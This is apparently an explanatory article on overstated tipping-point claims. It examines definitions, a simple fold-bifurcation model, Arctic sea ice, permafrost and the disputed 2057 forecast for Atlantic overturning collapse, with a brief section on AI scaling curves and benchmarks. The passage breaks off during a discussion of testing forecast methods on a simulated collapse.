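# Overstated abruptness in climate tipping-point claims and in AI capability thresholds

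## What a tipping-point or threshold claim asserts

A tipping point is a critical value of some pressure on a system, such as global temperature or the flow of fresh water into an ocean, beyond which the system reorganises. Climate scientists have proposed tipping points for ice sheets, ocean currents, forests, frozen ground and coral reefs, and they use the term "tipping element" for a large part of the Earth system that may have one. People who study artificial intelligence make similar claims, for instance that a new ability appears once a model passes a certain size, or that a certain amount of computation will bring advanced AI. In both fields, some claims went further than the evidence on how abrupt or permanent the change would be, or on where the threshold lay. A system without a threshold can still change greatly and quickly, so doubt about a threshold is not evidence that the system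 is safe or will change slowly.

The usual definition of a tipping point comes from the sixth assessment of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. It describes a critical level past which a system "reorganizes, often abruptly and/or irreversibly". The IPCC's *Progress Reports* (2026) reprint that definition alongside objections from a workshop of climate scientists, who found it vague. Because of the words "often" and "and/or", the definition can cover both a sudden change that reverses easily and a permanent change that takes thousands of years. Most people who read the term in a newspaper will picture a change that is both sudden and permanent.

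### Where the term came from

In 1957 the political scientist Morton Grodzins used "tipping point" for the share of non-white residents at which white families began to leave American neighbourhoods in large numbers. The economist Thomas Schelling later modelled the process. Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025), in *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, trace the phrase from there into climate science and add that empirical evidence has put even the original neighbourhood case in dispute. Malcolm Gladwell's bestseller *The Tipping Point* (2000) made the phrase popular. His model was the epidemic, in which a small push at the right moment changes everything at once. Russill and Nyssa (2009), in *The tipping point trend in climate change communication*, point out that it then became easy to confuse the image of a glass falling over with that of a disease spreading.

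The NASA climate scientist James Hansen (2005), in *Is There Still Time to Avoid ‘Dangerous Anthropogenic Interference’ with Global Climate?*, warned a scientific meeting in San Francisco of "tipping points beyond which there is no redemption". He was more careful when he discussed Arctic sea ice, which he described as having a potential tipping point because ice loss lets the ocean absorb more sunlight. He then said that this was "not a runaway feedback or instability". One of the first prominent uses of the term about climate therefore included a case that the speaker did not think would run away.

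*The Washington Post* had printed tipping-point warnings on its front page by January 2006. But Russill and Nyssa searched 929 scientific articles on "global climate change" from 1993 to 2003, and another 607 from 2003 to 2007, and found no mention of tipping points. In 2008, Timothy Lenton and colleagues gave the phrase a technical meaning, a critical threshold at which a tiny disturbance can qualitatively change the state or development of a system. They cited Gladwell as a precursor. They also conceded, as Kopp and colleagues note, that few tipping points had been convincingly established, and justified their survey partly by the political demand for temperature targets.

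### Five claims in one word

A sentence such as "the ice sheet will tip at 2 °C" can contain five claims:

1. A threshold exists.
2. Change past it is abrupt, meaning fast compared with a stated timescale, usually that of the pressure causing the change.
3. The change sustains itself: it goes on even if the pressure stops, until the system reaches a new state.
4. The change is irreversible: removing the pressure does not undo it within a stated period.
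5. The location of the threshold is known.

Evidence for any one of abruptness, self-perpetuation and irreversibility is seldom evidence for the other two. The Global Tipping Points report (2023) lists the three as separate qualities, and its definition allows for tipping that is not abrupt.

Iron has a magnetic threshold but almost none of the other properties on the list. It loses its spontaneous magnetism when heated past about 770 °C and regains it at the same temperature when cooled. Physicists know this temperature well, and the magnetism fades smoothly to zero as the iron approaches it. Water, by contrast, can stay liquid well below 0 °C before it freezes, while ice melts at 0 °C, so the temperature of the change depends on whether the water is being cooled or heated. Abrams, Pereira and colleagues use this contrast between two types of phase transition in *Integrating tipping point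 concepts across diverse systems* to show that a critical value does not by itself imply any resistance to reversal.

An irreversible change can be slow. Ice-sheet loss is self-reinforcing and irreversible, but Kopp and colleagues deny that it is abrupt on human timescales. Abrams and colleagues do call a collapse lasting millennia abrupt, because the ice took far longer to build up. The two groups don't disagree about the facts; they judge speed against different timescales. The IPCC's sixth assessment judged abruptness against the typical rate of change in the system's own history, and the workshop participants wanted to compare the response with whatever drives it instead. An abrupt change also doesn't require a threshold. Börner and Dijkstra point out in *To tip or not to tip* that a system that responds in simple proportion to pressure will jump if the pressure jumps.

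A change that sustains itself can still be reversed at once. The squeal from a microphone too close to its loudspeaker continues without further input, but it stops when somebody turns the volume down. A change can also be irreversible without sustaining itself. Nobody can undo the extinction of a species by hunting, but the decline need not sustain itself, since each death takes a hunter.

Shallow lakes are an intermediate case, in which the change persists but can be reversed with enough money and effort. Fertiliser running into a clear lake feeds algae, the algae shade out the plants that hold the sediment down, and the water turns murky. To clear it again, people usually have to cut nutrients far below the level at which it turned murky, or dig out the sediment.

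The weakest part of the claim is often the level of warming at which the threshold lies. The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) carries warm surface water north and returns cold water at depth. One review estimated, with low confidence, that it would collapse at between 1.4 and 8.0 °C of warming. A scientist may have good physical grounds for expecting a threshold and still be unable to say whether this century's warming will reach it.

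### A model with two states

The standard picture of a tipping point fits in one equation:

dx/dt = F + x − x³

Here x is the state of the system, F is the outside pressure, and dx/dt is the rate at which x changes. The term x pushes the system away from zero. The term −x³ pulls it back, weakly near zero and strongly far from it. When F is zero, the system can rest at −1 or 1. It can also balance at 0, but the slightest nudge sends it towards one of those two states.

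If the system starts in the low state and F rises slowly, x changes little at first. By F = 0.30 the low state has moved from −1 to −0.79, and the ridge has moved from 0 to −0.34. At F = 0.385 the two meet at x = −0.58 and disappear, which mathematicians call a fold bifurcation. x then rises to 1.15, the only resting place left.

The system stays in the high state when F is lowered back below 0.385, and x settles at 1 when F reaches zero. The system returns to the low state only when F falls below −0.385, where the high state vanishes and x drops from 0.58 to −1.15. Between the two critical values, the state depends on the system's history, a property called hysteresis.

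Even in this textbook case, the speed of the transition depends on how far F exceeds the threshold. If the system starts at −1 and F is held at 0.80, x reaches 1 in about 3 units of time. If F is held at 0.40, barely past the threshold, this takes about 19 units because the net push near x = −0.58 is so small. If F drops back to zero before x passes zero, the system returns to −1 without tipping. Crossing a threshold and tipping are therefore separate events. In simulations with a related equation, Börner and Dijkstra found that a system with a lot of inertia tipped well after the pressure had crossed the critical level, and that a system could exceed that level briefly without tipping.

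By contrast, a system whose resting state follows the curve x = tanh(10F) has only one resting state for each value of F. As F rises from −0.2 to 0.2, x rises from −0.96 to 0.96, which looks as sudden as the fold on a graph with a wide enough horizontal axis. But if F goes halfway back, x does too, along the same path, and at a fixed F no disturbance can push the system into a different resting state.

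A record of how a system responds to rising pressure may not show whether a steep shift is reversible. A direct test is to reverse the pressure, but nobody can do that at will for the climate, and even this test can mislead. Börner and Dijkstra note that a purely linear system with inertia will follow different paths up and down if the pressure changes quickly, even though it has no tipping point. In most real cases, the main evidence is therefore knowledge of the mechanism. Researchers also disagree about whether a steep reversible shift should count as tipping. Börner and Dijkstra's proposed definition and test would include some of these shifts.

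### Feedback gain

Whether a change sustains itself depends on the strength of the feedback behind it. An amplifying feedback is a process by which a change causes more change in the same direction. Its gain, g, is the further change that one unit of change causes. An initial change of 1 brings a further g, which brings a further g², and so on. As long as g lies between zero and one, the sum is finite:

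1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g)

A gain of 0.5 doubles the initial change, and a gain of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. With a gain of one or more, the change grows until something else limits it.

According to Abrams and colleagues, one degree of Arctic warming removes roughly 2.5 million square kilometres of sea ice, and the darker surface then adds 0.3 to 0.5 °C of regional warming. Read as a gain of 0.3 to 0.5, this feedback turns each initial degree into a total of 1.4 to 2 degrees. The added warming is large, but it eventually stops. Knowing that a system has a "positive feedback" is therefore not enough to tell whether a change in it will continue on its own.

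Gain can also vary with the state of the system. In the two-state model, it is the strength of the amplifying term relative to the restoring one, or 1/(3x²). It is 0.33 at x = −1, rises to 0.54 at x = −0.79, and reaches one at the fold. Between x = −0.58 and x = 0.58, it exceeds one and the change drives itself. The gain has dropped to 0.25 by x = 1.15, which is why the climb ends there. When the gain g is close to one, small errors in it have large effects. Raising g from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles the total from ten to twenty. A model that gets a feedback slightly wrong can therefore predict a tipping point where none exists, or miss a real one.

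### Tipping by level, by chance and by speed

When F passes 0.385, the system tips because the pressure on it has reached a critical level. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) describes two other causes of tipping, random disturbance and the speed at which the pressure changes, and shows all three kinds of tipping in a simple model of the Earth's energy balance.

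Random disturbance is the easier of the two to see in the two-state model. When F is zero, a shock must push x from −1 past the ridge at 0, a distance of 1, to tip the system. At F = 0.30, the ridge is only 0.45 away, so a run of smaller shocks can tip the system even though F stays well below 0.385. In an ecosystem, the shocks might be droughts or fires.

The two-state model cannot show rate-induced tipping. At x = −0.58 the net push equals F − 0.385, which is negative whenever F is below the threshold of 0.385, so a system that starts in the low state stays there however fast F rises towards it. The model lacks a safe state that moves a long way as the pressure changes, with the ridge following behind.

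Börner and Dijkstra simulated a system of this kind. As the pressure in their equation rises from 0 to 0.7, the safe state moves from 3 to 4.65 and the ridge from 1 to 3.55. The pressure never reaches its critical level of 1. The system kept up with its safe state when the rise took 200 units of time, but when the same rise took about 143, the ridge overtook the system and it fell to zero. An ecosystem could likewise die back under a fast rise in carbon dioxide but survive the same rise over a longer period. In at least one climate model, the fate of the AMOC depends on the rate of the rise as well as its size.

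The route to tipping affects whether there is any advance warning. As F nears the fold, the two-state system recovers more slowly from small disturbances, and at F = 0.38 recovery takes about ten times as long as at zero. This slowing is the best-known early warning signal, a statistical sign that a system may be losing stability. Abrams and colleagues caution that tipping by speed or by chance does not produce it. A record without this signal therefore offers little reassurance when the pressure is rising fast.

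### An unknown threshold, or no single threshold

Readers may assume that a wide range such as 1.4 to 8.0 °C contains one true threshold that better science will find. This is sometimes correct. The two-state model without noise, for example, has a threshold of 0.385, whether or not anyone has calculated it.

In other systems, the threshold has a single value only when other conditions are fixed. People often quote 40% deforestation as the point at which large-scale dieback of the Amazon rainforest would begin. According to Abrams and colleagues, the forest might stay stable with half its trees gone under some combinations of temperature, rainfall, carbon dioxide and fire, and collapse after losing a fifth of them under others. The threshold depends on all these variables, and 40% is its value under one set of conditions. Warming can bring the forest closer to the threshold even if no more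 trees are cut.

A system may also have no single critical level of warming. Kopp and colleagues argue that if the AMOC had one, identical histories of greenhouse gases should give identical outcomes. But in some global climate models, the circulation collapses in some runs and not in others, even with the same gases. The circulation in those models may well have two states and a fold, but the outside pressure alone does not determine when it moves between them. In that case, research can estimate a probability of collapse for each emissions path. More study would make that estimate more precise, but would not produce a threshold temperature.

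Kopp and colleagues think this uncertainty makes tipping points a poor basis for setting targets, while Abrams and colleagues think poorly mapped thresholds strengthen the case for caution. These positions can be reconciled, because risk can grow with every increment of pressure even when there is no sharp threshold. Neither view supports a confident claim that a system is safe just below a particular temperature and lost just above it.

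### Scaling curves and benchmark scores

Evidence for thresholds in AI comes largely from two kinds of measurement. A scaling curve shows how the performance of AI models changes with the resources used to train them, measured by the number of adjustable values in the model, the amount of training text or, very often, the amount of computation. The horizontal axis is normally logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplies the computation by the same factor, such as ten. The vertical axis may show pretraining loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts text it has not seen.

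A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. The practical minimum is the score expected from blind guessing, which is 25% on a test with four options per question, and the maximum is 100%. Researchers can also plot these scores against training computation to get a scaling curve for a single benchmark.

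## Arctic sea ice and permafrost: proposed tipping points that look gradual

Arctic summer sea ice was the first proposed climate tipping point. Most specialists no longer regard it as one, although Kopp and colleagues note that reviews of tipping points still often include it. The status of permafrost, ground that stays frozen for at least two consecutive years, is still disputed. Both shrink as the world warms, and both have feedbacks that amplify the loss. Researchers disagree about whether those feedbacks ever become strong enough to make the loss self-sustaining.

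### The forecasts of an ice-free summer

The case for a tipping point rested on the ice-albedo (reflectivity) feedback, in which the ocean absorbs more sunlight as ice retreats, melting more ice. In some simple models of the Earth's energy balance, this feedback gave polar ice two stable states, but the results depended heavily on how the modellers represented other processes.

Arctic sea ice then shrank to a record September low in 2007 and again in 2012, which seemed to confirm the worry. Wieslaw Maslowski, an oceanographer in the US, and Peter Wadhams, a sea-ice physicist at Cambridge, expected the first ice-free summer around the mid-2010s. By convention, "ice-free" means less than 1 million square kilometres of ice, since some lingers along the northern coasts of Canada and Greenland.

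In September 2016 Arctic sea ice shrank to about 4.14 million square kilometres, tied with 2007 for the second-lowest minimum on record, according to Nature World News (2016). Ten years later the minimum was 4.60 million, according to the US National Snow and Ice Data Center's bulletin *Arctic sea ice minimum ties for tenth lowest* (2026). No year has broken the 2012 record low. In *Minimal Arctic Sea Ice Loss in the Last 20 Years*, England, Polvani and colleagues (2025) call the predictions of an ice-free summer before 2020 "overly alarmist" in hindsight.

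The forecasters had extended a steep trend, and the feedback made it plausible that the trend would continue or steepen. But several later studies, which England and colleagues cite, found that natural swings in the ocean and atmosphere contributed at least as much as human influence to the rapid loss of the 2000s, so part of the trend was temporary.

But the ice has not recovered. The 2026 minimum was nearly 15% below that of any year before 2007 (Thoman 2026, *Arctic 2026 Sea Ice Minimum*), and a typical minimum is now 34% below the average of the early 1980s.

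### Removing all the ice in a model

In *Recovery mechanisms of Arctic summer sea ice*, Tietsche, Notz and colleagues (2011) used a climate model to turn all the sea ice in the Northern Hemisphere to water on 1 July, then let the model run undisturbed. They chose that date to maximise the ice-albedo feedback, because the water would have refrozen at once if exposed earlier and absorbed less sunlight if exposed later. They repeated the experiment with start dates every 20 years from 1980 to 2060, with three runs for each, in a warming climate where summer ice normally disappeared from about 2070.

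September ice extent returned to its usual range in the fifth year of the 1980 runs, the fourth year of the 2000 runs, and the second year of the 2020 and 2040 runs. The ice recovered faster as the climate warmed, partly because there was less of it to replace. A system approaching a fold, the kind of threshold in the two-state model, should instead recover more and more slowly.

The energy budget explains why. In the first summer the dark ocean absorbed about 25 watts per square metre more sunlight than usual, and its top layer warmed by 2.7 °C. But ice insulates the ocean, and without it the water lost heat quickly once the sun was gone. By November the extra heat flowing upwards had reached almost 40 watts per square metre, and the air was nearly 11 °C warmer than normal. The warm air radiated more heat to space, but the larger effect was that it drew in less heat from lower latitudes.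 By then the surface water had cooled to its freezing point, and new ice formed rapidly because thin ice grows much faster than thick ice.

The ice-albedo feedback amplifies ice loss within one summer, but most of the extra heat escapes the following winter. Only part of the loss carries over to the next year, so the feedback gain over a full year is below one.

Tietsche and colleagues removed all the ice in their model, the largest possible loss, so their experiment was a good way to find a second, ice-free summer state under the same climate if the model had one. They concluded that a tipping point for summer ice was "unlikely to exist". Their model was fairly coarse, and a single summer without ice warmed only about the top 50 metres of the ocean, so the experiment did not test the effect of decades of accumulated heat. But many other studies, using both simple and complex models, support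 the conclusion.

In the same work's undisturbed model run, summer ice fluctuated strongly from year to year between 2000 and 2040, when it was declining fastest. Tietsche and colleagues attribute these fluctuations mostly to changes in how thick the ice was in different places, but someone looking for early warning signals might have taken them as a sign of an approaching threshold.

### Ice loss in proportion to emissions

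If there is no threshold, the area of summer ice should shrink roughly in proportion to global warming, and therefore to the total carbon dioxide that people have emitted. Long-run observations fit this well. Julienne Stroeve of University College London found that each tonne of carbon dioxide emitted between 1979 and 2024 was associated with the loss of about 2.5 square metres of September ice, according to e-mc2.gr's *Dramatic slowdown in melting of Arctic sea ice surprises scientists*. At that rate, 400 billion tonnes, or about ten years of current global emissions, would correspond to a loss of about a million square kilometres.

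The relation also seems to work in reverse. In model runs where the climate cools again, the ice grows back along the same line. The regrowth lags when plotted against carbon dioxide, because temperature takes time to respond as the gas declines. This lag looks like hysteresis, but it disappears when the ice is plotted against temperature.

Global Tipping Points, in *1.2.2.2 Sea ice* (2023), concludes with high confidence that Arctic summer ice is not a tipping system, in line with the IPCC's 2021 assessment. The loss could still be fast, and the same chapter projects the first ice-free summer before 2050 in every emissions scenario. After the record lows of 2007 and 2012, critics faulted climate models for losing ice too slowly, so models without a tipping point seemed at the time to understate the danger.

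Winter ice may have a threshold past which loss is abrupt. In some models, its loss speeds up sharply once the winter maximum drops below about 8 million square kilometres, roughly the area of the Arctic Ocean and its adjacent seas. The acceleration comes mostly from geography, because a 100-kilometre northward retreat removes much more ice when the ice edge is in the open central ocean than when it is in the narrow straits to the south. Several modelling studies nevertheless found the loss fully reversible, and Global Tipping Points reports little evidence that it sustains itself.

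### The slowdown since 2005

A linear trend over 45 years can include long periods of little change. England and colleagues found that September ice declined by only about 0.3 million square kilometres per decade from 2005 to 2024. This was four to five times slower than its fastest decline, and too slow to distinguish from no decline. The slowdown appeared in every month of the year. Ice volume had also barely changed for at least 15 years.

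The slowdown in Arctic sea ice loss happened while global temperature reached record highs, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the linear relation. England and colleagues searched large sets of climate model runs for similar pauses. Averaged across models, nearly 20% of the runs lost less ice than the real Arctic did over the same 20 years, even though greenhouse gases kept rising. Natural variability can evidently hide the trend for that long. Bi Haibo's team traces part of the slowdown to faster warming in the North Pacific (Chinese Academy of Sciences, *New Study Reveals North Pacific Warming Slows Arctic Summer Sea Ice Loss*, 2025).

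In the runs with such a pause in ice loss, the pause had nearly a one in two chance of lasting another five years and a one in four chance of lasting another ten. After it ended, those runs tended to lose ice about 0.6 million square kilometres per decade faster than the long-term trend.

Some researchers instead interpret the record as a shift around 2007 to a regime of thinner ice. The 20 lowest minimums on record all occurred in the last 20 years. However, ordinary variability on top of a steady decline can produce the same pattern, and the winter data no longer fit a stable plateau. Chan, Silvano and Josey (2026) report in *Record-low 2025 and 2026 ice extents restore Arctic winter sea-ice decline* that average extent in February and March fell by 0.93 million square kilometres between 2024 and 2025, the largest year-to-year drop in the satellite record. With 2025 and 2026 included, the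 20-year winter decline is statistically significant again, although the September trend since 2007 is still flat.

### The claim of a sudden methane release

Permafrost and the sediments beneath it hold large amounts of carbon, some of which can escape as methane, a powerful greenhouse gas. Natalia Shakhova and colleagues found methane bubbling up from the shallow seabed north of Siberia and warned that as much as 50 billion tonnes could escape abruptly as the frozen seabed thawed. In 2013 Gail Whiteman, Chris Hope and Peter Wadhams, who had also forecast an ice-free summer, estimated the economic damage if 50 billion tonnes escaped between 2015 and 2025. They linked the release to the loss of sea ice, which would let the shallow water warm.

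The entire atmosphere contains only about 5 billion tonnes of methane, so nobody could have missed such a release. It did not happen.

There were physical reasons from the start to doubt that subsea permafrost would release methane abruptly. The sea flooded this permafrost over the last 18,000 years, as the last ice age ended, and the water above it is close to 0 °C most of the time. *Permafrost and Freshwater Systems in the Arctic as Tipping Elements* (Brovkin, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that thaw from the top takes centuries to millennia, and that most of the thawing happens at the bottom, where heat rises from the Earth's interior. A few warm summers make little difference at that depth. *There Is No Climate Tipping Point* (2023), an essay from the Breakthrough Institute, an American environmental think tank, also describes methane from deep seafloor deposits as a trickle over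 centuries and millennia.

Bubbles in the water are evidence that methane is escaping, but not that the rate has risen or is about to. The claim of a sudden release was wrong about the speed, but the amount of carbon at stake is very large. Brovkin and colleagues cite an estimate of 2,800 billion tonnes in subsea permafrost, with a range from about 1,500 to 5,000.

### Many local thresholds and a gradual total

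Permafrost soils hold 1,100 to 1,500 billion tonnes of carbon, about twice as much as the atmosphere held before industrialisation. Journalists have often called this store a "carbon bomb", which suggests that little happens until warming reaches a critical level, and then everything thaws at once.

Permafrost thaw can sustain itself on a small scale. Where the ground contains a lot of ice, melting makes the surface collapse, and meltwater gathers in the hollow. The dark pond absorbs sunlight and warms the frozen ground beneath it, which melts more ice and enlarges the pond. The pond can keep growing even if the climate stops warming. Even if the ground later refreezes, the lost ice and the old land surface do not return.

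In *No respite from permafrost-thaw impacts*, Nitzbon, Schneider von Deimling and colleagues (2024) reviewed the processes that speed up thaw and asked at what scale each could sustain itself. They found self-sustaining and irreversible thaw locally and regionally, but no process that would take hold across the whole Arctic at a particular level of global warming. The total response to warming was close to linear.

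Abrupt local changes can add up to a gradual total. Suppose there are 1,000 patches of frozen ground, each of which thaws completely when warming reaches its own threshold. If the thresholds are spread evenly from 1 to 6 °C, every extra tenth of a degree in that range thaws 20 patches, and the number still frozen falls almost in a straight line. If they are spread evenly from 3.0 to 3.2 °C, each patch behaves the same way, but a tenth of a degree in that range thaws 500, and the number still frozen falls abruptly.

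Real permafrost resembles the first case because its thickness and temperature vary widely. It is more than a kilometre thick in central Siberia, but thin and close to melting elsewhere.

The patches could still thaw together if each thaw triggered the next. Carbon from thawed ground does connect them, because it warms the whole planet, but the connection looks weak. *Monitoring the Multiple Stages of Climate Tipping Systems from Space* estimates 0.13 to 0.27 °C of additional warming by 2100. Even if only 2 °C of other warming produced the upper figure, thaw would add less than 0.15 °C per degree, a gain of under 0.15. In the example, a gain of 0.1 would raise the number of patches thawed by each tenth of a degree of other warming from 20 to about 22.

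Some permafrost thaws abruptly. Heatwaves have set off landslides of thawing soil in Canada, Alaska and Russia, so one extreme summer can push many places over their thresholds together. Global models do not yet include abrupt thaw, although ground prone to it holds about half of the permafrost region's carbon in 20% of its area. Brovkin and colleagues cite a projection that, under high emissions, abrupt thaw would add about 40% to the net emissions from gradual thaw by 2300. The models therefore probably underestimate the carbon release, even if they correctly show that permafrost thaw has no global threshold.

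### Why some researchers keep permafrost on the list

David Armstrong McKay and colleagues, in their widely used 2022 review of tipping elements, agreed that summer sea ice loss has no threshold. They kept winter ice in the Barents Sea, north of Scandinavia, as a regional tipping element, though Global Tipping Points later found no clear support for that. They also kept permafrost, mainly because, as Brovkin and colleagues explain, the lost carbon took thousands of years to build up, so the loss is permanent on any human timescale. That permanence can be enough to count as a tipping point under the IPCC's broad definition.

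Nitzbon's team does not dispute that the change is permanent. The two sides differ mostly over whether an irreversible change without a global threshold should count as tipping. But the label matters, because a reader who sees permafrost on a list of tipping elements will probably assume it has a critical temperature.

Brovkin and colleagues' more substantial objection is that frozen ground responds slowly, so the warming so far will eventually cause more thaw than has happened yet. They suspect that the eventual response will be less linear than the response so far. Some areas may even have two stable states, one with much carbon in the soil and one with little, and might not regain their old carbon stocks if temperatures returned to pre-industrial levels. This is a hypothesis, but a near-linear response up to 2100 would not rule it out.

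Proponents of a permafrost tipping point also cite the end of the last ice age, when atmospheric carbon dioxide jumped three times, by 10 to 12 parts per million each time. Thawing permafrost is a plausible source. But each jump coincided with abrupt warming, so the release could be abrupt without a threshold. Permafrost was also far more extensive then. These episodes are better evidence that rapid warming can release carbon rapidly than that permafrost has a tipping point.

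### Harm without a threshold

If all permafrost tipped at 5 °C, warming from 1.5 to 2 °C would do it little damage. In the example, where the thresholds are evenly spread, the same half degree thaws 100 of the 1,000 patches. Nitzbon and colleagues conclude that the real Arctic likewise has no safety margin within which permafrost loss would be acceptable. *Thawing permafrost*, a press release from the Alfred Wegener Institute, the German polar research centre that led the work, puts the total loss of permafrost at 5 to 6 °C of warming, with more and more regions thawing as temperatures rise to that level.

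Damage from thawing permafrost is already a practical problem for people who live on it. *A Review of Abrupt Permafrost Thaw* cites an estimate that by 2050 thaw could damage 120,000 buildings, 40,000 kilometres of roads and 9,500 kilometres of pipelines, affecting about 3.6 million people. Shrinking sea ice changes how much light reaches the water, which disrupts the food web.

Gradual loss also means that cutting emissions helps at any stage, since there is no critical temperature beyond which the rest is lost anyway. If temperatures later fell, sea ice would return within years, but the ground ice and soil carbon in permafrost could take centuries or millennia to recover.

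## The Atlantic overturning circulation: a dated collapse and a disputed threshold

The case for a tipping point is stronger for the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) than for sea ice or permafrost. Oceanographers have known since 1961 of a feedback that could shut it down, and at least one complex climate model has simulated a collapse. Two more specific claims went beyond this evidence, one about the date of a collapse (with a central estimate of 2057) and the other about its threshold (about 4 °C of global warming).

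### The salt-advection feedback

The AMOC carries warm, salty surface water north. The water loses heat to the air on the way and sinks around Greenland and in the Nordic Seas, because cold, salty water is dense. The flow is about 17 sverdrups (Sv), where one sverdrup is a million cubic metres of water per second.

The current brings much of the salt that makes the water dense enough to sink. If extra rain or meltwater dilutes the northern surface, less water sinks and the current slows. It then delivers less salt, which makes the surface even fresher and slows the current further, a loop called the salt-advection feedback. A slower current also delivers less heat, so the northern water cools and becomes denser, but this opposing effect appears to be weaker.

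The American oceanographer Henry Stommel put the feedback into a simple model in 1961. A later version simplifies it further by holding temperatures fixed. Let q be the strength of the flow, as a fraction of what it would be if north and south were equally salty. Fresh water enters the north at a rate F and slows the flow, while the flow carries fresh water away. In suitable units, the two balance when

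F = q(1 − q)

At F = 0.16, the flow is at 0.8 of its full strength, and at F = 0.24 it is at 0.6. The right-hand side peaks at 0.25, when q is 0.5. If F rises past 0.25, the flow can no longer remove fresh water fast enough, and the model switches to a weak circulation in the opposite direction. It stays in that state when F falls again, as long as any fresh water is still coming in.

The feedback gain in this model is (1 − q)/q, where q is the flow. The gain rises from 0.25 at a flow of 0.8 to 0.67 at 0.6, and reaches one at 0.5, where the slowdown becomes self-sustaining. The model leaves out winds, sea ice and the other oceans. The review *Atlantic overturning* says it is unclear whether the real circulation can switch off in this way.

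A collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation would have severe effects. Van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024), in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, added fresh water to the North Atlantic in a complex climate model, slowly enough that the ocean's own feedbacks caused most of the weakening. After about 1,750 simulated years, the flow fell from 10 to 2 Sv within a century. Several European cities became 5 to 15 °C colder, and the Amazon's wet and dry seasons swapped. The simulation kept greenhouse gases at pre-industrial levels, so global warming did not offset any of the cooling.

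### From slower recovery to a date

In 2023 Peter Ditlevsen, a climate physicist, and Susanne Ditlevsen, a statistician, both at the University of Copenhagen, published *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*. Their central estimate, assuming continued emissions, was a collapse in 2057, with a 95% range of 2025 to 2095. The World Climate Research Programme (WCRP) reported this as a possible collapse around mid-century, "or potentially any time from 2025 onwards".

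Their method relies on an early warning signal seen in the two-state model, where recovery from disturbances slows as the system nears the threshold. Suppose random weather keeps pushing the circulation away from its resting state, and it recovers at a rate of λ per year. After one year, a fraction e^(−λ) of a disturbance remains, and this fraction is also the correlation between one year's value and the next. If the pushes are independent and have constant strength σ, the variance (the average squared distance from the resting state) settles at σ²/(2λ).

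If λ falls from 0.5 to 0.1 per year, the year-to-year correlation rises from 0.61 to 0.90. The variance grows fivefold, because new disturbances arrive before the old ones have faded. A researcher who sees both rise in a long record therefore has some reason to suspect that the system is losing stability.

Estimating a date requires extrapolating the recovery rate, λ, to zero. Near a fold, λ² is proportional to the remaining distance to the threshold, so if the pressure increases at a constant rate, λ² falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the threshold. If λ fell from 0.5 to 0.4 over the past century, λ² fell from 0.25 to 0.16 and, at the same pace, would reach zero in another 178 years. A modest error in today's λ can move that date by centuries. The remaining time is 96 years if λ is really 0.35, and 426 years if it is 0.45.

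The Ditlevsens fitted the equation for a fold to the whole record instead of drawing a line through λ². They used maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. This method uses the data more efficiently, but the date still comes from projecting the fitted course forward to the fold.

### The assumptions behind 2057

Continuous measurements of the AMOC across the Atlantic began only in 2004, so the Ditlevsens used surface temperatures going back to 1870 as a substitute. They took the temperature of the subpolar North Atlantic, south of Greenland, and subtracted twice the global average. In their fitted model, the pressure on the circulation began to rise in 1924. Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024) examined how the estimated collapse date changes when the assumptions behind it fail, in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of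 major Earth system components*.

The Ditlevsens' most basic assumption is that a threshold exists. Ben-Yami and colleagues generated 10,000 artificial records from a system that cannot tip, in which the random disturbances gradually became more persistent. The Ditlevsens' method gave a collapse date for every record, so a date from this method is not evidence that a threshold exists.

Even a circulation with a fold need not follow the particular equation that the Ditlevsens fitted. All folds look alike very close to the threshold, but they can differ further away, and nobody knows how close the AMOC is. When Ben-Yami and colleagues applied the method to a two-variable version of Stommel's model, which does have a fold, the estimated dates were too early. The usual checks of fit did not reveal this error, and their results were about as good as they had been for the real Atlantic data.

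The method also treats disturbances as independent pushes whose effects fade quickly. The fitted recovery rate is about 3.1 per year, so most of a disturbance should be gone within four months. But in climate models, the AMOC varies most strongly over periods of 5 to 100 years, and a slow natural swing like this can look like the start of a collapse.

The Ditlevsens also assumed that the pressure on the circulation had grown steadily since 1924 and would continue to do so. Air pollution probably held back some of the weakening in past decades by reflecting sunlight. The warming effect of carbon dioxide would continue its historical linear trend only under the most extreme of the standard emissions scenarios. Because the date of a collapse depends on what people emit, better statistics cannot remove this problem.

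It is also uncertain how well the temperature of one patch of ocean represents the circulation. This patch has cooled while most of the world warmed, and a weaker AMOC is one explanation. But winds and other atmospheric changes also affect its temperature, and its link to the AMOC varies over time. The subpolar currents may also have their own tipping point. In the Ditlevsens' dataset, using a different temperature index could move the estimated collapse date by 70 years.

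The choice of dataset mattered much more. Ships took few measurements in the 19th century, so the compilers of global temperature records have to fill large gaps. The procedure behind HadISST, the dataset the Ditlevsens used, pulls values towards the average where measurements are missing. This damps the early variability, so the variance rises as coverage improves, even if the ocean hasn't changed. When Ben-Yami and colleagues applied the same method to another standard dataset, the predicted collapse moved to after the year 3000. Changing the index as well moved it beyond 4700. A third dataset comes in 200 versions that reflect its uncertainties. Their predicted dates spanned thousands of years, and in some cases almost a quarter of the versions gave no collapse.

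With these data uncertainties included, the estimated collapse date ranged from 2050 to never. The published range of 2025 to 2095 reflected only the statistical error that would remain if every assumption were correct.

Later forecasts with similar dates are not always independent evidence. *Machine-learning prediction of tipping with applications to the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation* (2024) reports consistent time windows from four types of data. But one of the four is artificial data generated by the one-variable temperature model, using parameter values already fitted to the Atlantic record.

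### Trying the method on a simulated collapse

A direct way to test a forecasting method is to apply it to a collapse whose date is known. *Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation* (2010) describes attempts to do this with ancient climate shifts. Van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra did it with their simulated collapse. They applied the Ditlevsens' method to stretches of about 150 years of simulated temperatures and compared the estimates with what later happened in the model.

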